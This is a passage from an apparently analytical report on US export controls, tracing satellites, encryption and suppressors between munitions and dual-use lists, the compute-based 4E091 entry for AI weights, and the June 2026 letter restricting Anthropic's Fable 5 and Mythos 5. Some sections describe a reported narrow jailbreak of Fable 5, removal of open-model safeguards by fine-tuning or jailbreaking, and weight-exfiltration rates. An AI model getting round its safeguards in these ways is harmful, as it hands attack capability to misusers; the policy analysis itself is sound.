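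The government had changed the rules twice while the case was pending. The White House announced the second change in September 1999, four months after the government lost on appeal. The timing suggests that the litigation added to the pressure, but the rules might have changed without it.

### Satellites: an incident and an act of Congress

Commercial communications satellites moved in both directions between the lists. The government transferred them from State to Commerce in stages between 1992 and 1996. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed shortly after launch. Loral engineers took part in a review of the accident, and its findings reached China without a State Department license. Members of Congress feared that such advice would also make Chinese missiles more reliable, because space rockets and long-range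 missiles share much of their technology.

Congress put satellites and related items back on the USML through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999. The change took effect on March 15, 1999, about three years after the crash. The law also took away the President's power to reverse the transfer, so the ordinary review under section 38 could no longer return satellites to Commerce.

By one widely quoted estimate, American manufacturers' share of the commercial satellite market then fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. Companies blamed the ITAR, including the see-through rule, which also covered European satellites containing American defense articles. The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without ITAR-controlled parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets.

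State doubted that the controls had done so much damage, and there are other explanations for the fall in market share. Demand for satellites weakened after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, and European governments supported their own manufacturers. Customers order only a few dozen large communications satellites in a good year, so a handful of contracts can shift the shares a lot. The market for satellites without ITAR parts is good evidence that some buyers wanted to avoid American controls. But the fall from 83 to 50 percent cannot show how many sales American manufacturers lost to the controls, because it also reflects these other factors.

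In 2012, the Defense and State Departments advised Congress that most commercial communications satellites could move to Commerce's control without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 restored the President's authority to move them but kept a ban on exports to China. State and Commerce issued paired rules in May 2014, and most of the satellite changes took effect that November. Commerce put the satellites in the 9x515 group on the CCL, while State kept control of spacecraft with more sensitive military or intelligence capabilities.

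An incident put satellites under the ITAR, and foreign competition and industry lobbying later helped get them out. Moving them back took more than 15 years, five times as long as the original move.

### How a civilian market wears away an entry

Most changes are smaller, and often only part of an entry leaves the list. One example in State's 2025 revisions to the USML is the entry for controlled reception pattern antennas. Satellite navigation signals, such as those from GPS, are weak, so a jammer on the ground can easily drown them out. These antennas combine several receiving elements to strengthen signals from the satellites and suppress interference from other directions. Both military aircraft and civilian navigation systems need this protection.

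In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (January 2025), the State Department set out to remove these antennas from the USML when they are used for positioning, navigation and timing. It cited growing commercial use and noted that other countries that made the antennas did not control them as munitions. It also changed the speed thresholds for some other anti-jam antennas. One entry, for example, had covered antennas that could switch beams within 50 milliseconds. The new limit was one millisecond, so slower antennas left the list without any change in how they worked.

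The January rule did not release everything State intended. A commenter pointed out that another paragraph still covered some civilian antennas because they could detect the direction of a signal. State also noticed that a broad entry for counter-jamming equipment could regain control of some items it was trying to release. It fixed both problems in the final rule that August, and the changes took effect on September 15. Some anti-jam navigation systems remained on the USML because State thought they still gave a critical advantage.

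The same rule removed lead-free birdshot from an entry for ammunition with tungsten or steel cores. State concluded that the birdshot had no inherently military function and gave no critical advantage, and Commerce treats it as EAR99.

A civilian market does not always keep an item off the USML. In 2025, State added large underwater drones to the list over objections from the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg Discovery and others. Kongsberg said its vessels mainly served civil purposes such as ocean research and the oil and gas industry. State accepted that some of the drones had civil uses, but kept the entry because a buyer could easily turn one into a weapon. It set the threshold at 3,000 pounds, as the smallest size that would allow "significant weaponization", such as carrying torpedoes or naval mines. To be covered, a drone must also be able to operate without human interaction for more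 than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles.

State kept the civilian drones on the munitions list but created a license exemption for them. Companies can use it to temporarily export vessels of up to 8,000 pounds, and to provide services such as repair, for scientific research, infrastructure work, or search and rescue. They cannot use it to transfer ownership or control to a foreign person. State could treat a general-purpose AI model the same way, listing it as a munition but making it easier to export for civilian uses.

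Revising an entry can also accidentally drop an item from a list. The State Department rewrote an entry for intelligence equipment in 2014, and later realized that exporters might read the new wording as excluding some intelligence-analysis software. It corrected this with a temporary modification, which it was still extending in August 2026.

### Suppressors: similar facts, a different decision

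A suppressor reduces the noise of a gunshot. When State moved many firearms to Commerce in 2020, commenters asked it to move suppressors too, since they were widely available, including from foreign manufacturers. State agreed that they were available but kept them on the USML, because they help hide where a shot came from and so make it harder for an enemy to fire back.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a review to focus the USML "solely on our most sensitive and sophisticated technologies". The paired interim rules of July 2026 scheduled the transfer for about 19 months after that order, more than six years after the earlier refusal. State kept control of suppressors specially designed for fully automatic weapons, which have few civilian uses and have features such as better heat dissipation.

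State gave four reasons for its new position: growing civilian use around the world, the benefits of quieter guns, the number of foreign manufacturers, and the greater ease of making suppressors. Much of this was not new. Commenters had raised foreign supply in 2020, and a 2011 government study had recommended suppressors for noise control. State also relied on growing global use, though it acknowledged elsewhere in the rule that it did not know how common suppressors were worldwide. The facts may have changed somewhat, but the administration's goals for the list probably changed more.

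The firearms industry and gun owners had also wanted the change. *Trump Administration Moves to Streamline Suppressor Exports* (2026), in the National Rifle Association's magazine *American Rifleman*, describes it as completing the transfer that began in 2020. The State Department expected American companies to benefit from better access to foreign markets.

Commerce still controls the suppressors, generally for the same reasons as the guns they fit. The Commerce Department (2026) expects about 200 additional license applications a year and will generally review them case by case. Officials applied the standard of "critical military or intelligence advantage", or one close to it, both when they refused to move suppressors in 2020 and when they removed them in 2026, so the phrase leaves them a lot of discretion.

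### Which pressures apply to software that people can copy

Civilian use can spread much faster for software than for hardware, because anyone can copy a published program at almost no cost, while a company has to build every antenna it sells. In 1996, the government tried to deal with this by treating the posting of encryption code online as an export, unless the poster took precautions against foreign downloads. By 2000, most open-source encryption required only an email to the government.

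The U.S. Export Control Reform Act provides for an assessment of whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in sufficient quantities. For satellites, quantity depends on factories and skilled workers. Copies of an open-weight model are plentiful, so the assessment would depend almost entirely on quality.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how hard that can be to judge. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports tests of its hacking ability by British and American government institutes. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. On a set of 41 software flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times.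 It was therefore a substitute for many purposes, but not for the most advanced attacks. The next release could change that, long before officials finished revising an entry.

Lobbying would depend on how developers distribute their models. Like the satellite manufacturers, a company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access could lose foreign customers to competitors because of controls, so it would have good reason to lobby for a transfer to Commerce or a narrower entry. A developer that gives its weights away may have fewer sales to lose, but researchers who rely on those weights could challenge the controls in court, as Bernstein did.

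Incidents push items back toward the USML, and copying matters most in these cases. When Congress returned satellites to the USML, it could still control every satellite that had not left the country. Clinton also kept open the possibility of returning encryption to the USML if Commerce's controls became inadequate. But returning software to the list can only restrict new versions and further exports from the United States. It cannot recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

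Officials would therefore need to classify a dangerous model before its developer published the weights. At that point, they would have little of the evidence about civilian use and foreign supply that supported moving encryption, satellites and suppressors between lists.

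## Classifying model weights by training compute

American officials have put AI on the Commerce Control List in two ways. In 2020 they listed a kind of image-analysis software, defined by its purpose. In 2025 they listed the weights of very large models, defined by the number of operations used to train them. The 2020 entry seems to have lapsed, and the government has rescinded the 2025 one.

### A temporary entry for satellite-image software

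The 2020 entry, 0D521, was the first American control on a kind of AI software. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), it covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used for images. The network's task had to be analyzing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, or point clouds, which are sets of points with coordinates. The software also had to do all of the following:

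- give users a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples
- even out differences in scale, color and rotation among the examples
- train the network to detect the object from those examples
- use the trained network to find the object in other images.

An intelligence analyst could use such a program to find tanks, and a city planner could use it to count houses. Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada, and BIS reviewed applications case by case. The only license exception was for US government agencies.

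The law firm Paul Hastings pointed out that "specially designed" made the entry narrow, because software that could train a network on satellite images was not covered unless someone had developed it for that purpose. The entry also required all four features, so it did not cover a program that did the same work through typed commands instead of a graphical interface. Exporters could tell whether the entry applied by reading a product's manual, but developers could avoid it by leaving out any one feature.

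0D521 belonged to the temporary 0Y521 series, in which "Y" stands for the letter of the product group. Commerce can add an item to the series only if the Defense and State Departments agree that the item may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. The classification lasts one year, after which the item becomes EAR99 unless BIS extends the classification or moves the item to a permanent entry.

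BIS can extend the classification twice, by a year each time, but only if the United States has asked the relevant international group to adopt the control too. After that, BIS can extend it only if the Under Secretary who heads the bureau decides that doing so serves national security or foreign policy.

The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the pandemic kept the members from formally meeting in 2020 and left them too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. BIS used both extensions, which kept the entry in place until January 6, 2023. The official table, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still lists that as the date the software becomes EAR99 and records no later extension, so the control appears to have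 ended because nobody acted to keep it. Items in the State Department's Category XXI, by contrast, have no expiry date.

### What 4E091 covered

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mostly with advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, which covered "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". Parameters are the model's weights. The entry did not use the phrase "specially designed", and it applied regardless of the developer's purpose.

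BIS feared that hostile governments and terrorists would use advanced models to develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance. Developers build in safeguards against such uses, but the safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. A thief would need to steal the weights only once to be able to copy them and send them anywhere.

The rule put no new limits on using a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to a model on someone else's servers. A company in Brazil could therefore use an American model this way even if it could not get a license to hold the weights.

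BIS chose training compute because it considered compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used. Compute is also a practical measure because developers of advanced models set a compute budget before training, so they can know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold.

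BIS chose 10²⁶ partly because government experts expected models at that level to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The experts were already worried about models below it, but BIS thought controlling those would be ineffective because their weights were stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

### Counting the operations

BIS explained how to count operations with a simple example. Suppose one layer of a model has N parameters. Running one piece of data through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backward through the layer to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore requires 6N operations, and training on D pieces of data requires:

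operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up its training text. The formula gives these results for four hypothetical training runs:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | At or over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 405 billion | 41.2 trillion | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 16.6 trillion | 9.96 × 10²⁵ | No |
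| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

If a model with a trillion parameters would be just over the compute threshold, its developer could keep it off the list by leaving out about 2 percent of the training text, and it would probably perform almost identically. Any numerical threshold has this problem, including the thrust limit for jet engines.

The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters on every token. Some models use only a small share of their parameters for each token and need correspondingly fewer operations, so for them N should be the number used per token. Counting all their parameters could greatly overestimate their training compute.

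The count included fine-tuning and other later training, but not collecting and selecting data. BIS also wanted to stop developers from staying under the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

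For example, suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and 20 percent of those operations use text written by the company's large unpublished model. Training the large model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and generating the text took 10²⁴. The small model's total is then 1.11 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold, although its own training accounts for less than a fifth of that total. If 9 percent of the operations had used such text, the total would have been 2 × 10²⁵.

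### Published models moved the line

4E091 did not cover published weights, however much compute went into them. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. For instance, small research groups could use them to study safety, and small companies could use them to build specialized products such as translation tools.

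Closed models were also exempt if they were weaker than the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. To apply this exemption, officials would have estimated how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. If that estimate had risen to 2 × 10²⁶, the effective threshold for closed models would have doubled.

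The best published model did not have to be American, so a Chinese company could have loosened American controls by releasing a strong model. This makes sense if the published model is a substitute for the controlled one, but an average over common benchmarks could hide important differences between them. Kimi K3, for example, came much closer to the leading American models on a simulated network attack than on the most serious kind of software exploit.

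Many companies train open models further for their own purposes. BIS exempted the resulting models unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the estimated number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The fixed amount is 2 × 10²⁵ in the rule's preamble but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the entry itself.

Suppose the best open model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and matching it would take an estimated 9 × 10²⁵ as well. If a company trained that model with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations and kept the new weights closed, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, but the new model would be exempt because the added training was small enough. If the company added 3 × 10²⁵ instead, 4E091 would cover the new model unless the company published its weights.

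### Weights as technology

The letter E in 4E091 classified weights as technology, although the same rule describes AI models as "software programs". Either label is defensible. Weights resemble software because a computer loads them and runs calculations with them. But they are separate from the code that uses them. BIS noted that a model's code and design are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while a model without trained weights produces meaningless output. On this view, weights are information needed to make a program work, which is closer to the Commerce Department's definition of technology.

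Classifying weights as technology rather than software mattered most for foreign employees. If BIS had called weights software, a laboratory could have argued that they were like object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover, and shared them with foreign staff in the United States. As technology, weights clearly fell under the rule, so an American company might have needed a license before an Indian engineer in California could work with the company's model. BIS avoided this by exempting people who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 partner countries and territories.

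BIS used a different comparison to cover models trained abroad. It treated a data center as a "plant", the chips inside as the plant's major components, and the weights much like goods the plant produced. If a French company had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model in Paris on chips covered by the American rules, the weights would have come under those rules too. Fine-tuning the model later on other chips would not have exempted the weights.

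### Who could receive the weights

A new exception, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), let exporters send listed weights to many companies without a license. The recipient had to be headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners, which included Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The recipient could keep the weights in most countries, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

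The recipient also had to store the weights securely, under conditions set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation. The storage devices could not hold other organizations' data, and the operator had to screen staff and watch for insiders who might steal the weights. The operator also had to limit how much data could leave through each connection to the model. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract all the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

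A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. A thief copying 127 kilobytes a second, far less than an ordinary home internet connection carries, would have the whole file in six months.

License Exception AIA was not available for exports to a Brazilian company with no parent in a partner country, and BIS would have presumed that it should deny a license. The same model weights could go to a Japanese company without a license application.

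### What a compute count leaves out

The number of training operations does not show whether a model has a military purpose. A company could spend 10²⁶ operations on a model for translating novels or on one for planning air strikes, and 4E091 would treat them alike. 4E091 would also miss small military models. Suppose an army trains a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of intercepted radio messages to identify enemy units. The training takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold of 10²⁶ is about 17 million times higher.

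0D521 had the opposite weakness. It could cover a small program with an obvious intelligence use, but not a general-purpose model that happened to be good at reading satellite images, because nobody had specially designed the model for that.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. BIS acknowledged that companies with better private methods could get more capable models from the same compute. A developer that halved the operations needed could match a model trained with 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations using only 5.1 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. A less efficient developer could exceed the threshold with a worse model. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

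Much of a model's ability can come after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 10²⁵ to train the model to find flaws in software. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, so the model stays off the list even if the second stage made it very good at hacking. Other improvements involve no training, so they add nothing to the count. For example, a user can give a model tools for running code or let it work longer on each problem.

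These weaknesses matter less if officials use compute only to decide which models to examine. The number of training operations is objective, and developers can calculate it before a model exists. Neither a benchmark nor an inquiry into purpose offers both advantages. But BIS used compute to decide which weights needed a license, with no separate test of what a particular model could do. It even used the number of operations to decide which models were weaker than the best open model and therefore excluded.

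### The end of the rule

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. That May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It did not formally rescind it for another 18 months, so 4E091 stayed in the regulations unenforced. When the government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it sent the company a letter.

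The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, effective November 19, 2026. BIS says it never enforced them. 4E091 was in the regulations for 22 months, but there is no enforcement record to show how well its threshold would have worked.

The November rule covers the computing power used to train and run models. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center, in any country, that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because it did not think they posed the same threat. This lets officials take some account of what the computing is for, which 4E091 did not. But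 they have to rely on what data centers know about their customers, because the same chips can train a recommender system or a military model.

### China's draft list

China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, computing clusters and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

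The draft would restrict companies from deploying listed models overseas, but it would not cover foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. Like the American rule, it was meant to control where a model is kept while letting developers sell its use abroad. This protects the developer's business and makes copying harder, but it does little to stop foreign customers from misusing the model, so that job falls to the developer.

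The two governments differ more on open models. China would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. This suggests that a Chinese developer might need permission before releasing a new model on the list. Under the American rule, a developer could publish any weights without a license.

Although China's list is not yet final, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until it takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The United States did almost the reverse with 4E091, which was legally in force while exporters did not have to comply with it.

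### Can a license requirement work for open weights?

Khawam objected in September 2026 that published weights cannot be recalled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point and adds that users can get around an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or jailbreaking it (tricking it into ignoring its rules).

The way 4E091 treated publication is open to a serious objection. A company needed a license to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but it could post them online for everyone, including that laboratory, without one. BIS could defend this gap in 2025 because the developers of the most advanced models closely guarded their weights, but that defense would fail as soon as one of them decided to publish.

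The objection does not rule out a control that applies before publication. Even a temporary delay could help. BIS hoped that a slower spread would give people time to understand each generation of models and prepare defenses. But a delay would achieve little if a foreign developer is about to publish an equally good model.

Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that licensing open models would require developers to check who their users were, which would destroy "the core of open access", and that export controls do little about misuse at home. Both points are right, although a government could avoid the checks on users by reviewing each model once, before release, and either allowing or refusing publication. That would preserve open access only for the models it approved.

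Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but does not want them exempted from rules on reducing risk. It favors requiring developers to reduce significant, foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This duty could apply to both open and closed models and would cover domestic misuse, so it seems better suited to the problem than an export license. However, a developer who misjudged the risk still could not take back released weights.

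Requiring a license to publish weights may also restrict speech, an objection Vagle raised in October 2026. In *Bernstein*, the appeals court treated a license requirement for publishing encryption source code as a prior restraint, though it later withdrew the ruling. Researchers who publish weights so that others can study a model could make a similar argument.

The free-speech objection is weak against 4E091 as BIS wrote it. The entry did not restrict publication, and it mostly covered private transfers of files that companies wanted to keep secret. A company that copies its weights to a data center in another country is not trying to communicate ideas to anyone. The government could also argue, as it did about Karn's diskette, that it was controlling what the file could do, not the ideas in it.

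The objection would be much stronger against a rule that required a license to publish. The government could still argue that people download weights mainly to run them, and that would be true of most users. But some researchers examine weights directly to learn how a model works, and the rule would stop them from sharing what they study. A narrow rule with clear criteria, a short deadline for officials and a right to go to court would be more likely to survive, because the court in *Bernstein* objected to broad discretion, open-ended delay and the lack of judicial review.

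## Controlling named models by letter: the June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without adding anything to the Commerce Control List. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent their developer, Anthropic, an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

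### Eighteen days

Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good at hacking, and had held it back from wide release. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The government then acted quickly:

- June 12: The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.
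- June 26: Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of organizations at more than 100, all of them US companies or federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline.
- June 30: Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
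- July 1: Fable 5 returned for users worldwide, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also based on a copy of the letter, reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

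The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role when a House committee asked him in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

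Two days after the letter, a senior official gave a different emphasis, blaming the way Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

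Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model.

The two accounts partly concern different risks. Anthropic described the one jailbreak it had seen, while the government worried about what foreign spies could do with the model if its safeguards failed. That worry was reasonable, since Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos's hacking ability. But officials published no evidence that Fable 5's safeguards had failed badly or that a foreign intelligence service was using it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

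Lutnick's stated reasons for easing the controls concerned Anthropic as well as its models. He wrote on June 26 that appropriate safeguards were in place for the trusted partners. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, he also cited "significant progress" in the negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. Access to the models apparently depended at least partly on the company's relationship with officials, which would not affect how a jet engine is classified.

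### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** authorizes Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
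- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. BIS can do this if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS does not have to write a list entry first. Even an EAR99 item can need a license, depending on who might use it. However, the model must be subject to the EAR, and giving someone access to it must count as an export, reexport or transfer.

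Kessler testified that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because BIS can send an is-informed letter without formal approval from the departments that review license applications.

The directive was a dual-use control, although some commentary called it a munitions designation. Lutnick relied on the statute and regulations that govern dual-use exports and did not put the models on the USML. The confusion is understandable because he required a license for every destination, which is the normal rule for munitions. But the models did not become defense articles, so Anthropic did not have to register with the State Department as an arms manufacturer, and helping a foreign customer use the models did not count as a "defense service".

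### Is a model "technology"?

Information counts as technology only if it is necessary to develop, produce or use something. Drawings for a missile easily qualify. It is harder to say what an AI model is necessary for, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any such purpose. The firm says that if the models themselves were the controlled items, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

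Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this view, officials were right to stop the transfers first and settle the technical questions later.

The government could also argue that a model is subject to the EAR as software, even if it is not technology. That might justify requiring a license to send the model abroad. It would not justify restricting foreign employees in California, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled software. An important part of the directive therefore depended on the models being technology.

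Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised another possibility, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses. Each answer a model gives might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. If a foreign user asked for the design of a controlled missile part and the model provided it, the company would have released that design to a foreigner, even though the weights never moved.

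The essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers might help to develop. Most of the answers did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to information is not a release. These are strong objections to using the theory to defend this directive. The theory would better support a narrow rule against giving foreigners certain kinds of technical help.

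### Is remote access an export?

People usually use a frontier model by sending requests to the developer's servers. The weights stay on those servers, and only requests and answers cross the border. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which remain on the BIS website. The rule that created 4E091 also put no new limits on access through an API.

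Lutnick treated access itself as a controlled release. If he was right, a Canadian in Ohio could trigger a deemed export by sending a question to a server in Virginia. Companies would also have to consider people who use the model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig warns that a foreign employee might reach it through a sales platform or coding tool that automatically sends it requests.

The security argument for controlling access is good. Someone who uses ordinary software remotely gets the result of a calculation, but someone who uses a model with strong hacking skills might get a working attack, so a foreign intelligence service might not care whether it holds the weights. This is a reason for Congress or BIS to change the rules, but it does not show that the existing rules already covered access. In November 2026, BIS took a legally safer route to controlling remote access to computing power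 by requiring licenses for the chips that go into data centers.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The shutdown suggests that a hosted model has one, because Anthropic controlled the servers and cut off every user by midnight. The objection is much stronger for models whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Can rules about certain countries cover the whole world?

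Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users in particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement also applied to a hospital in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but says that using this ground for a worldwide requirement, whatever the use, is unprecedented.

The government could reply that Chinese intelligence might open an account through a front company in Canada, and that Anthropic had no reliable way to detect this. That risk makes a broad control more reasonable for an online service than for a jet engine, which has to be shipped somewhere. But the front company could just as easily be in Delaware, and the directive did not restrict American users. If the possibility of diversion alone were enough to justify a control, the country limits in section 744.22 would mean very little for anything sold online.

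The worldwide requirement may therefore have needed section 4817, which sets out an interagency and public notice process. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process before treating the models as emerging technology. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) also asks on what basis Commerce could bypass the process if it had not followed it. Kessler testified that there was no interagency review, which seriously weakens the government's position unless it can show that interim controls are exempt from the process.

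Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. The authority does seem plausible for a license requirement aimed at China and Russia. The legal case for a worldwide requirement is weaker, particularly if it covers access to models as well as transfers of weights.

### A dropped lawsuit and a stalled bill

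Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

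Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Much as in Philip Karn's suit over his encryption diskette, the government relaxed the control before a court had settled whether it was lawful.

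Congress has not settled the question either. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as still in committee.

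Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The bill's supporters have also been thinking mainly of chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses it as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using the cloud to access American chips they cannot buy. The bill would help the government only with the question of access, and a court could still ask whether a model is an item subject to the EAR.

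### A letter compared with a list entry

| | The letter to Anthropic | An entry on the Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | In force at once, three days after the models' release | Weeks to years |
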